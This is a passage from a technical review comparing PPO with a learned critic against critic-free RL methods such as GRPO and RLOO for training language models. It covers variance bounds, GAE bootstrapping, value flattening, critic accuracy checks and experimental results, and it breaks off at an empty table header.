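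The bound is only an upper limit, and it does not cover GRPO's group baseline or PPO with bootstrapping. Wei and colleagues also measured the noise of GRPO's estimate, relative to the squared length of its average, in two simulated control tasks. Increasing the number of actions from 5 to 200 raised this relative noise from 13 to 533 for a pendulum (41 times) and from 144 to 4,032 for a running robot (28 times). This is close to proportional to the 40-fold increase in actions. They did not measure this in language models.

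An exact critic would prevent much of this growth. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage of a token is the change it makes to the chance of success. Under an exact value function, these changes are uncorrelated, so their average squares add up to the variance of the outcome. For 0-or-1 rewards, that total is at most 0.25, however long the response is. With a prompt-level baseline, each token's advantage has the full variance of the outcome, so the total for 1,000 tokens at a 50% success rate is 250. These totals leave out the gradient magnitudes, so they are not gradient variances, but they are the best theoretical reason I can derive from these results to expect critics to matter more on long tasks.

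### What an inaccurate critic adds

Write $e(s)$ for the critic's error at a partial response, its prediction minus the true value, with $e = 0$ once the response has ended. Averaging the GAE estimate over everything that can follow token $a_t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}_t \mid s_t, a_t] = A(s_t, a_t) - e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k \ge 1} \lambda^{k-1}\, \mathbb{E}\left[e(s_{t+k}) \mid s_t, a_t\right]$$

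where $A$ is the true advantage. The error at $s_t$ does no harm, because it acts as a baseline. The later errors depend on where the token leads, so they are bias, and training pushes the policy towards text that the critic overrates. With $\lambda = 1$ the whole sum disappears.

A critic error that is the same everywhere does little damage, as Greensmith and colleagues also found, because it shifts the predicted value of every option equally. The choice to stop is an exception because the critic makes no further prediction for a finished response, so a constant overestimate makes continuing look better than stopping.

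Wei and colleagues describe the effect of this bias through the angle between the estimated gradient and the true one. For a batch of $B$ rollouts, the expected cosine of that angle is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $c$ is the cosine for the estimator's average and $\nu$ is its noise relative to the squared length of that average. If bootstrapping reduces $c$ to 0.8, no batch size can raise the cosine above 0.8. A critic that lowers both $\nu$ and $c$ can thus help with small batches and fall behind GRPO with large ones.

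GAE weights the actual outcome by $\lambda^{T-t}$ in the advantage of token $t$, so $\lambda$ determines how much the outcome can correct the critic. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and a 1,000-token response, the weight at the first token is $0.95^{999}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-23}$, and it exceeds 1% only for the last 90 tokens.

The reward can still reach the first token indirectly, through what the critic has learned from earlier rollouts. In a 1,000-token response, the outcome keeps half its weight at the first token if $\lambda$ is about 0.9993, which is why some developers raise $\lambda$ with response length or set it to 1.

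### The argument that generation is a one-step choice

The case for dropping the critic often starts from the fact that only complete responses earn a reward. The *ReMax* paper argues that this makes the task close to a single-stage problem. For the same reason, Ahmadian and colleagues treat the whole response as one action.

He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, reach a conclusion that sounds similar, but with a different argument. They consider it unrealistic to give intermediate tokens zero reward, since a reader can grasp the main idea of a response after reading four fifths of it. They instead assume that each token has a true but unknown reward and that the response's score is the sum of these rewards. Under this assumption, they prove that the score alone is enough for an unbiased policy gradient.

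Without discounting, developers do not need token-level rewards to get the right gradient on average, provided the score adds up what they care about. The score splits into rewards earned before token $t$ and rewards earned from token $t$ onwards. The earlier rewards depend only on the text already written, so they act as a baseline and add nothing to the average gradient.

The theorem concerns bias, not variance. Multiplying a token's gradient by the full score includes earlier rewards, which add noise. Even an unbiased estimate can require far too many rollouts to become accurate. He et al. conjecture that PPO has a theoretical advantage over GRPO, ReMax and RLOO, partly because its learned critic provides a more accurate baseline.

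The one-step description cannot make the estimate less noisy either, because it is equivalent to giving every token the same advantage. The factor of $T$ in the variance bound therefore remains. Partial responses can differ in value even when all intermediate rewards are zero, as the three-step example showed.

### The value-gradient hypothesis

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that critic-free methods work despite the noise in long responses because the policy's own backward pass supplies some of the information that a critic would.

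They begin with an idealised model whose actions are continuous, with random noise added to each one. Backpropagation can then compute the derivative of the final reward with respect to each earlier internal state. Averaged over rollouts, this derivative equals the value gradient, the slope of the value function at that state, so the algorithm obtains the value gradient without fitting a critic.

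Derivatives cannot pass through the discrete tokens that a real language model samples, but they can pass through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier positions. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the remaining gap at each step by a constant times $\sqrt{H_t/\log|\mathcal{V}|}$, where $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of the policy's uncertainty, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the vocabulary size. They expect the gap to be small across most of a response because most tokens are close to certain after pretraining.

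This bound has two problems as an explanation for the success of critic-free training. It is weakest where the policy spreads its probability over several possible tokens, which is where credit assignment matters most. The errors also add up over later positions, so the bound weakens as responses get longer.

The idealised and real backward passes also carry different quantities. With an outcome reward, the idealised pass starts at the end of the response with the gradient of the reward. GRPO's pass starts at every token with the advantage times the gradient of that token's log probability. The resulting signal shows how changing an earlier state could make the sampled continuation more likely, but not which parts of the continuation contributed to the reward. The error bound covers only the missing path through sampling, not the use of log-probability gradients in place of the reward gradient.

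PPO with a critic runs the same backward pass through the policy, and the paper lists PPO among the critic-free methods. So even if the hypothesis is correct, it does not explain what training loses without a critic. Its main practical prediction is that reinforcement learning should help most at pretraining checkpoints that already transmit a usable signal and still have room to improve.

### How accurate a critic would have to be

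The results above do give a rough standard for a critic. Leave gradient lengths aside, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the reward on a prompt, and use the critic only as a baseline, with $\lambda = 1$. It then produces a less noisy advantage than RLOO at position $t$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e(s_t)^2\right] < \text{Var}\left(V(s_t)\right) + \frac{\sigma^2}{G-1}$$

The first term on the right measures how much the true chance of success varies between partial responses to the same prompt, and the second is the noise in the group mean. At the first token, the first term is zero. There, for a prompt with a 50% success rate, the critic's typical error has to be below 19 percentage points to beat a group of eight, and below about 6 to beat a group of 64. Halfway through the earlier example, where partial responses have either a 90% or a 10% chance of success, the critic can beat a group of eight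 with a typical error of up to 44 points.

Bootstrapping sets a much higher standard, because the critic has to estimate the differences between neighbouring positions accurately. The squared changes in the true value add up to at most 0.25 on average, so the typical change per token in a 1,000-token response is at most 1.6 percentage points. A few decisive tokens may account for most of the total, which would make their changes easier to detect but the others even smaller. None of these theorems can establish whether a trained critic meets either standard, since that depends on how well it generalises to partial responses it has never seen.

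## How accurately trained critics predict success partway through a response

To check a critic's prediction at some point in a response, researchers have the policy finish the response from that point many times. They call the average reward of these continuations the Monte Carlo value, and an accurate critic should predict close to it. When rewards are 0 or 1, the Monte Carlo value is the share of continuations that succeed.

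Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, ran this check on 64 responses to mathematics problems. They stopped each response at 19 evenly spaced positions and sampled 128 continuations from each. If the 95% confidence interval was wider than ±4 percentage points, they sampled more, up to a total of 256. When the true chance of success is 50%, even 256 continuations leave a margin of about ±6 percentage points, and the margin on the difference between two neighbouring positions is nearly ±9. The check can therefore detect large jumps in the chance of success, but not the changes of one or two percentage points that a typical token makes.

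Measuring the chance of success by sampling continuations also requires generating a lot of text. A continuation from a random point is about half as long as a full response, so sampling enough of them at each of 19 points in one response takes as much text as 1,200 to 2,400 full responses.

### Sampled continuations in place of the critic

VinePPO, a 2024 method, uses smaller samples of the same kind during training. It keeps PPO's policy update but drops the value network. At intermediate points in each response, the policy generates several continuations, and their average reward is used as the value estimate. These estimates are noisy but unbiased, and they never go out of date because they come from the current policy.

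PPO's value network often gave imprecise estimates on mathematical reasoning and failed to tell promising steps from unproductive ones. Sampling on problems from the MATH dataset shows that most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success and a few decide the result, a pattern that a critic's estimates should match.

Li and colleagues say that VinePPO assigns credit better, but note that its extra rollouts take a lot of compute as responses lengthen. Taking eight continuations at each of ten points adds about 40 responses' worth of text to every rollout. If responses double in length and the spacing between points stays the same, there are twice as many points and each continuation is twice as long, so the extra text quadruples. A learned critic doesn't need these extra continuations, so it remains attractive if it can be made accurate.

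### Value flattening

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on competition mathematics, setting $\lambda$ to 1. The Monte Carlo value often changed sharply between neighbouring points in a response, while the critic's prediction barely moved and sometimes moved the wrong way. They call this value flattening. It appeared in both correct and incorrect responses throughout training.

The critic learned to tell correct responses from incorrect ones. Li and colleagues averaged its predictions over each response and calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUC rose during training, while the share of variation in the critic's predictions that came from differences within responses fell. Each batch mixed 64 prompts, so part of the rise in AUC could come from the critic learning which problems are easy.

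Part of their explanation lies in the critic's loss. With an outcome reward and $\lambda = 1$, every token in a response has the same target, the final reward $R$. If $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar{v}$ is the average prediction over the response, the average loss over the response's tokens splits into two parts:

$$\text{mean}_t\left[(R - v_t)^2\right] = (R - \bar{v})^2 + \text{Var}_t(v_t)$$

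The first part of the loss depends only on the average prediction. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, so any variation adds to the loss. In the failed three-step response, the critic predicted 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a loss of 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31. A critic that predicted 0.5 at every step would have a loss of 0.25, even if 0.8 and 0.2 were the true chances of success at the last two steps.

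Over many rollouts, accurate predictions still give a lower loss than flat ones. If responses that begin with the good first step succeed 80% of the time, predicting 0.8 after that step gives an average loss of 0.16, while predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. The decomposition therefore explains only why a critic might make flat predictions when it has seen too few rollouts with similar text.

The other cause they propose is redundancy between neighbouring partial responses. These differ by one token, so the critic represents them almost identically and their gradients point in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues found that this similarity stayed high throughout training and was lower for tokens farther apart. An 8,000-token response therefore contributes thousands of similar gradients, which tend to move the critic's predictions up or down together.

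Li and colleagues used FrozenLake to test whether flattening also occurs outside language. In this small game, an agent crosses a slippery grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and researchers can compare the critic's prediction for each square with its true value. When they enlarged the grid and kept the training settings fixed, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate, so flattening is not limited to transformers reading long texts. But the critic also gets less experience of each square on a larger grid, so the test does not separate their two proposed causes from undertraining.

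Undertraining may also matter in the language experiments. The critic had a warm-up of only 20 batches, and its learning rate was four times the policy's, while developers of other systems have needed much higher ratios. But the share of variation within responses fell as training went on, and it would be expected to rise if the critic just needed more time.

### Training the critic at three positions

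Li and colleagues' remedy, SP³O, applies the critic's loss at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth position at 95%. The critic still makes a prediction at every token, and the policy update does not change.

With each response's average subtracted, the squared error of the method's critic against Monte Carlo values was 36% lower than PPO's at the 30% position, 11% lower at 60% and 21% lower at 90%. The method trains its critic at these same positions, so they are the most favourable places to measure it. Li and colleagues also compared each critic with the Monte Carlo values of its own policy, and the two policies had diverged during training.

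The trained policies improved as well:

| Base model | Benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics (7) | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | General reasoning (6) | 52.0% | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics (7) | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | General reasoning (6) | 64.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

SP³O outperformed PPO in mathematics by eight percentage points for the smaller model and two for the larger one. The two methods differ only in where the critic's loss applies, so this is good evidence that the quality of the critic affects what the policy learns, at least for the smaller model.

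The ablations make the proposed explanation less convincing than the remedy. Three, four or eight positions worked about equally well, but the benefit shrank sharply with 16 and almost disappeared with 64. In a response of 8,000 tokens, 16 evenly spaced positions are still about 500 tokens apart, so redundancy between close neighbours can hardly be the reason. Fixed positions at 20%, 50% and 80% of the response gave 44.7% in mathematics, while three random positions gave 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Yet the closest two of three random positions are on average an eighth of the response apart. Training at the same relative positions each time seems to matter, and neither the variance penalty nor redundancy explains why.

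Removing the extra position near the end lowered accuracy from 45.6% to 44.1% and raised the repetition rate from 1.1% to 18.3%.

### Whether critics get the direction right

A critic that underestimates every change could still be useful if it correctly predicted which steps help and which hurt. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing the sign of the critic's predicted change between successive points with the sign of the Monte Carlo change. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic's predicted change is also the difference between the advantages of neighbouring tokens, so if its sign is wrong, the token that should get more credit gets less.

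In one response, the policy correctly worked out that $\sin^2 x = 0$ in one case but then gave $x = 0$ as the only solution. The Monte Carlo value fell by 0.992, from near-certain success to near-certain failure, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Over all the responses tested, the critic got the direction of the change right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, compared with 50% for guessing.

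Some of this is measurement noise. Where the true change is tiny, the sign of the Monte Carlo estimate is almost random, and even a perfect critic would agree with it only about half the time. Wang and colleagues addressed this in a separate experiment. They froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained critics to predict its success. An ordinary critic scored 50.5% over all intervals and 51.2% over those where the measured change exceeded its estimated noise. That filter is lenient, and the test counts a one-point change as heavily as a 99-point one. Still, a critic that reliably detected decisive mistakes should have improved more when the filter was applied. Several researchers worked on both this paper and the one on value flattening, so the two results are not fully independent.

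Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, used a different test and found a weak but real signal in the critic's predictions. They sampled alternative next segments of a response, estimated the value of each from repeated continuations, and checked how often the critic rated the best one highest. An ordinary critic picked the best of two segments 60.4% of the time (guessing would give 50%), the best of four 38.8% (25%) and the best of eight 20.4% (12.5%). Since most steps barely change the chance of success, many of the wrong picks were probably only slightly worse than the best segment.

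On new problems from the distribution it had trained on, the critic's mean squared error was 0.067, a typical error of about 26 percentage points. By the rough standard derived earlier, the typical error must be below 19 points to beat the average of a group of eight at the start of a response to a prompt with a 50% success rate, so this critic is too inaccurate there. It could be accurate enough later in the response, once partial responses differ widely in their chances of success. On MATH-500, a set of easier problems, the typical error was 36 points.

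Shan and colleagues trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, tuning the learning rate and amount of data for each size. The errors were similar at every size and varied a good deal between random seeds. Because the policy was fixed, changes in the policy during training cannot fully explain why critics are inaccurate. General ability doesn't remove the errors either. GPT-5, prompted to estimate the same kind of probability, had a squared error of 0.164, or 0.129 when the prompt also gave the policy's size and average reward. Judging whether a partial solution is correct is a different task from predicting whether a particular model will finish it correctly.

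Shan and colleagues think a single forward pass does too little computation to predict values well. Others blame how developers train critics. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) trace much of PPO's instability to the handling of truncated responses and noisy prompts. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) concludes that a critic is not an inherent weakness if its inputs and targets are well designed.

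### Explained variance

Monte Carlo checks are too expensive to run at every update, so developers usually monitor explained variance instead. It needs only the rewards and predictions that PPO already has:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}\left(R - V_\phi(s)\right)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

A critic that always predicts the same number scores 0, and one whose errors vary more than the rewards scores below 0, with no lower limit. Adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change the score, so a critic can be far too optimistic and still score well.

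Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, connect this number to the critic's value as a baseline. If $V$ is the true value and $e$ is the critic's error, and the error is unrelated to the luck in the rest of the response, then

$$\text{EV} = \frac{\text{Var}(V) - \text{Var}(e)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

The score is positive exactly when the critic's errors vary less than the true values do. In that case, subtracting the critic's prediction leaves less noise than subtracting a constant. The highest possible score is $\text{Var}(V)/\text{Var}(R)$, which is below 1 whenever luck still affects the outcome. If half the partial responses have a 90% chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance, even a perfect critic scores 0.64.

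The constant the critic has to beat depends on which rollouts are scored. Pan and colleagues calculate the score among rollouts from a single prompt, so the constant is the group mean that a method like GRPO would use. Over a batch of many prompts, the constant is the average over all of them, which is much easier to beat. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that recognises which half a prompt belongs to and repeats the same prediction at every token also scores 0.64, even though it assigns no credit within a response.

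Neither AUC nor explained variance isolates changes within a response. AUC depends on the order of the predictions, and explained variance also depends on their size. *Limite 1B* (2026) plots both during critic warm-up, the period in which only the critic trains.

Negative scores are still a useful warning. Pan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. For about the first 150 steps, explained variance stayed low, gradients were unusually large, and the success rate was low and unstable. Learning was faster and steadier when they used the batch mean instead of the critic for the first 50 steps, or when they trained the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand. They also added random noise to the predictions of a well-trained critic on FrozenLake. Performance fell steadily as the noise increased, which suggests that the critic's accuracy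 affects performance, although the noise that caused complete collapse was 20 times the size of a typical value.

### What the T1 project measured

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of published critic measurements used here. The project, at Tencent, trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out long tasks in a Linux terminal. Each task got only one rollout per update, so there was no group of rollouts to compare, and the critic supplied the only baseline. The critic was as large as the policy, and $\lambda$ was 1.

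In a first run, the critic started without warm-up. Its explained variance was negative in 30 of 58 logged steps and began at −33.6, meaning that the variance of its errors was almost 35 times the variance of the rewards. In the main run, the critic started from weights already trained on about 14,600 terminal tasks. Its explained variance never went below zero and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86.

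Warm-up plausibly explains most of the early difference, but the two runs also differed in their tasks, starting policy and reward. The first used a 0-or-1 reward, while the second gave 1/20 of a point for each check the agent's work passed. The warmed-up critic also appears to come from the first run, so the project had already gone through the bad early phase once to get it.

The reward in the main run makes it easier for the critic to score well. Half the tasks had four checks or fewer, about a tenth had 20 or more, and the largest had about 35. A critic that could predict the number of checks from the task description would explain a good part of the variation in reward before the agent did anything. A score of 0.8 therefore shows that the critic was a good baseline across tasks, but gives little evidence of whether it detected the command that ruined a particular attempt.

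*Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains models to use tools, found similar explained variance on held-out rollouts. It rose from 0.52 after warm-up to 0.79 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.48 to 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter one. The method credits each segment with the difference between two predictions, so it depends directly on how accurate the critic is within a response, which explained variance cannot isolate.

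Yang and colleagues also varied the critic's learning rate in trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model. Raising it from 10 to 20 times the policy's rate lifted explained variance from −39 to +0.11, and a ratio of 30 shortened the warm-up further. With faster critic learning, explained variance first turned positive at step 30 instead of step 50. But the policy's reward stayed flat in every setting. Yang and colleagues concluded that the tasks and rewards were the bottleneck. When nearly every attempt at a hard task scores zero, a critic can predict those zeros very well without giving the policy anything to learn from.

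They are less careful about the main run. They note that the later gains on their benchmark came when explained variance was highest, and infer that the largest improvements need a well-calibrated critic. But benchmark performance and explained variance both rose over time, so the fact that they were high together is weak evidence. The policy also gained 6.8 percentage points in the first 10 steps, about as much as in the remaining 100.

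### What a flat critic still contributes

On mathematical reasoning, ordinary PPO therefore provides only a small part of the credit assignment that the critic is meant to make possible. The critic learns which prompts and responses are likely to succeed, but its predictions change little at the steps that decide the result. In the extreme case, it predicts the same value $v$ throughout a response. With $\lambda = 1$, every token then receives the same advantage, $R - v$, as happens within each response in RLOO. The critic's prediction then serves as a learned substitute for the group mean, so PPO needs only one rollout per prompt.

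An inaccurate critic can still be useful. With $\lambda = 1$ the critic is only a baseline, so its errors add no bias. Li and colleagues point out that the errors still matter because each batch is finite. In PPO, they can also change which tokens reach the clipping limit. How much the errors slow training depends on how they align with the policy's gradients, which neither Monte Carlo checks nor explained variance measures.

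A flat critic, which predicts the same value $v$ at every token, does much more damage when $\lambda$ is smaller. Every one-step error except the last is zero, so the advantage at token $t$ is $\lambda^{T-t}(R - v)$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, tokens more than 100 places from the end receive less than 1% of $R - v$. Developers who cannot show that their critic follows changes within a response so have good reason to keep $\lambda$ at or very near 1.

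Nearly all the Monte Carlo evidence comes from mathematics and from models of 14 billion parameters or fewer. In long agent tasks, a single command can visibly change a file or break a build, so a critic might detect its effect more easily than a subtle algebra error. Testing this would require restoring the whole environment at each stopping point and running the task many times from there. The T1 measurements do not include such a test.

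## Training experiments that match PPO against critic-free methods

To measure how much a critic helps the policy, researchers train the same model with and without one and compare the results, because the critic's accuracy does not determine how much it helps. Early comparisons gave conflicting results about which did better, probably in part because they differed in the number of rollouts per update and in how heavily PPO bootstrapped.

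### Short preference tasks

In February 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues compared PPO with RLOO on summarising Reddit posts and on chatbot dialogue. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, Pythia and Llama, against a learned reward model. GPT-4 then compared each response with a reference response. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

| Method | Baseline | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
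|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | critic | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | critic, λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | running average of rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | the other response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses | the other three responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO with four responses per prompt beat PPO by 10 to 32 percentage points, but on Llama most of the gap came from changes that kept the critic. Vanilla policy gradient keeps the critic but sets $\lambda$ to 1 and drops the clipping, which gained 20.3 of the 32.1 points. Replacing the critic with a running average added 3.0, and comparing several responses to the same prompt added the other 8.8. The experiment is therefore better evidence against bootstrapping than against critics. In a sweep over $\lambda$, PPO's training reward also fell steadily as bootstrapping increased,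 with $\lambda$ going from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0.

PPO also seems to have trained poorly on Llama. Its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, against 61 for RLOO with four samples per prompt, and the learning-rate search for PPO covered only two values. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), which announced a separate implementation of RLOO, found that RLOO's win rate was only competitive with PPO's, though RLOO used 50 to 70% less GPU memory and ran two to three times as fast.

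Ahmadian and colleagues attributed the success of simple methods to the strong starting model. After the first token, their Llama model put about 60% of the probability on a single token and over 90% on the top 16. Near-certain tokens and short responses both keep the gradient's noise low, but the gradient may be noisier for a response of 10,000 tokens.

### Control tasks

In *Learning Without Critics?*, De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) returned to the simulated control problems on which PPO was originally developed. They trained small networks on five tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) to making a humanoid walk, with ten seeds each. Besides GRPO, they tested PPO's clipped objective with a batch mean, a running average, a random number or no baseline in place of the critic. These critic-free versions performed similarly, and PPO with its critic clearly beat them on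 every task except CartPole, the only short task. On CartPole, PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse, which the researchers attributed to too many updates and a lack of tuning.

PPO's second advantage in this experiment was that it updated the policy more often. It updated after 128 steps in each of eight parallel environments, while the critic-free versions waited for complete episodes. An episode of HalfCheetah, a running robot, lasts 1,000 steps, so PPO got almost eight times as many updates from the same million steps. When PPO also had to wait for complete episodes, it did much worse on HalfCheetah. Being able to learn from unfinished episodes is a benefit of the critic, separate from the quality of the baseline.

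Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Group Policy Gradient*, got a more favourable result for sampled baselines by running more environments in parallel. Their method, GPG, averages the returns of all parallel rollouts at each time step, so its baseline changes over an episode, unlike GRPO's. They gave every run 200 updates and varied the number of environments:

| Parallel environments | HalfCheetah, GPG | HalfCheetah, PPO | LunarLander, GPG | LunarLander, PPO |
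|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 334 | 679 | −19 | −20 |
| 4 | 1,032 | 1,346 | 74 | 118 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 736 | 76 | 158 |
| 32 | 1,941 | 1,142 | 170 | 158 |
| 128 | 2,774 | 1,517 | 257 | 201 |

GPG fell behind with four environments and led on both tasks with 32 or more. The runs in the bottom row also used 128 times as much experience as those in the top row. For a fixed number of environment steps, Chen and colleagues generally got better results from fewer environments and more updates.

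The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. De Oliveira's team used groups of eight in their main comparison, a size at which the sampled baseline in GPG had not yet clearly caught up. They did find that GRPO performed worse with groups larger than eight, even after the same number of updates. But their groups mixed episodes with different starting states, so part of each estimated advantage reflected an easier or harder start. Language-model training avoids this problem because all the responses in a group start from the same prompt.

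### Agents that act over several turns

*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares PPO with critic-free methods for language models that act over many turns. The models shopped on a simulated website, WebShop, and pushed boxes in Sokoban. The table gives average rewards, and "crashed" marks runs whose reward collapsed during training.

| Task | Model | GRPO | PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
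| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning off | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Where GRPO did not crash, it matched PPO, so the critic's contribution here was stability. The researchers tried to prevent the crash on WebShop by removing the division by the standard deviation, removing the KL penalty, and using more tasks with fewer rollouts each. Only the last change helped, and it delayed the crash rather than preventing it. They did not report trying a lower learning rate. The simplest remedy for Qwen3 was to turn its reasoning off. GRPO then reached 0.78, well above anything PPO reached with reasoning on.

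With token-level advantages, PPO training diverged unless $\lambda$ was 1. At that setting the critic acts only as a baseline, so PPO's stability did not come from bootstrapping. On WebShop, the critic also let PPO spread 256 rollouts over 256 tasks, while GRPO covered 16 tasks. Differences in task variety cannot explain the crashes in Sokoban, because both methods used groups of 16 there.

Turn-PPO treats each complete turn as one action. The critic makes one prediction per turn, before the model starts writing, and $\lambda$ applies from turn to turn. With the preferred $\lambda$ of 0.9, the final outcome of a ten-turn episode keeps $0.9^9$, or 39%, of its weight at the first turn. If $\lambda$ applied over thousands of tokens instead, the outcome would keep almost none. Turn-PPO did better than ordinary PPO in every comparison, but it also clips whole turns at a time, and turn-level clipping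 occurred far more often than token-level clipping. The gain may therefore come partly from more cautious updates.

### Varying batch size and reliance on the critic together

All these experiments changed several things at once, and most recent claims for critics come from experiments at a single batch size. For example, SAO, a critic-based method for agents, used 128 rollouts per update. In November 2026, Wei and colleagues published a much larger comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, that varied batch size and the amount of bootstrapping together.

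| | Control | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | small network | Qwen2.5-3B Base | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Longest rollout | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens, 64 turns |
| Rollouts per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks were Pendulum, in which the policy swings up a pole and balances it, and HalfCheetah. Both gave a reward only at the end, as a verifier does. Only 96 of the runs trained language models, and nine of those produced all the terminal results.

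PPO and GRPO used the same policy loss, which ignores any token whose probability has fallen below half or risen above five times its value when the policy generated it. In the language-model runs, GRPO divided advantages by each group's standard deviation, while PPO normalised them over the whole batch. GRPO normally used a group of 16 rollouts per prompt, and PPO used one rollout.

To keep the amount of bootstrapping comparable across lengths, Wei and colleagues tied $\lambda$ to the number of actions $H$ in the rollout:

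$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

The actual outcome then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token of a long response, however long it is. The tested values of $\alpha$, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, give weights of 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51. Even $\alpha$ = 0.1, which bootstraps the most, sets $\lambda$ to 0.99 for a 1,000-token response and so bootstraps less than the common default of 0.95.

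### Alignment, noise scale and the crossover

Optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel the length of the gradient, so Wei and colleagues judge an estimator by its direction, using the cosine formula introduced earlier. Here $c$ is the cosine for the average estimate, which they call the alignment, and $\nu$ is the relative noise of a single rollout, which they call the noise scale.

In a batch of $B$ rollouts, noise multiplies the squared length of the gradient by $1 + \nu/B$ on average but leaves the average part along the true gradient unchanged. This gives the cosine model:

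$$\text{expected cosine} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500, and GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 2,000. (These numbers are invented.) Setting the two cosines equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO:

$$B^* = \frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G - c_G^2\,\nu_P}{c_G^2 - c_P^2} = \frac{0.64 \times 2{,}000 - 1 \times 500}{1 - 0.64} \approx 2{,}170$$

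| Rollouts per update | PPO's cosine | GRPO's cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 2,170 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 16,384 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

When batches are much smaller than both noise scales, the ratio $c^2/\nu$ determines how much each rollout contributes to training. This ratio is 0.00128 for PPO and 0.0005 for GRPO, so at these batch sizes one PPO rollout contributes about as much as 2.6 GRPO rollouts.

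The formula also gives a reason to bootstrap lightly. If a lighter setting raises PPO's alignment to 0.95 and its noise scale to 1,000, the crossover moves to about 8,260 rollouts. Beyond that point, GRPO's cosine exceeds PPO's by at most 0.05, and the two methods would look tied in a training run. If a longer task multiplies both noise scales by ten, the crossover also comes at ten times as many rollouts.

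Wei and colleagues tested the model in the control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million rollouts. They measured $c$ and $\nu$ in batches of 65,536 and used them to predict the cosine at smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO, and it had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the model predicts a higher cosine for GRPO than for PPO at every batch size.

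The model is less successful at predicting which method wins. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale averaged about 4,000, giving a cosine of about 0.97 in a batch of 65,536. PPO's cosine can be at most 0.03 higher, yet PPO with light bootstrapping still led at that batch size. The noise scale was measured at a limited set of checkpoints and may have been higher at other times. But the quality of single updates seems unlikely to fully explain PPO's lead, because over 5,000 updates the two methods can also produce different policies.

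### Scores by batch size

At the smallest batch size, PPO led in every control task except the five-action Pendulum. At the largest, GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO needed larger batches to take the lead in longer tasks, as the model predicts. In Pendulum, it took the lead over PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ at a batch size of 4 when the task lasted five actions, 256 when it lasted 25, and 65,536 when it lasted 200.

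The language-model scores show the same pattern. The mathematics column averages five benchmarks, and the terminal column averages two:

| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
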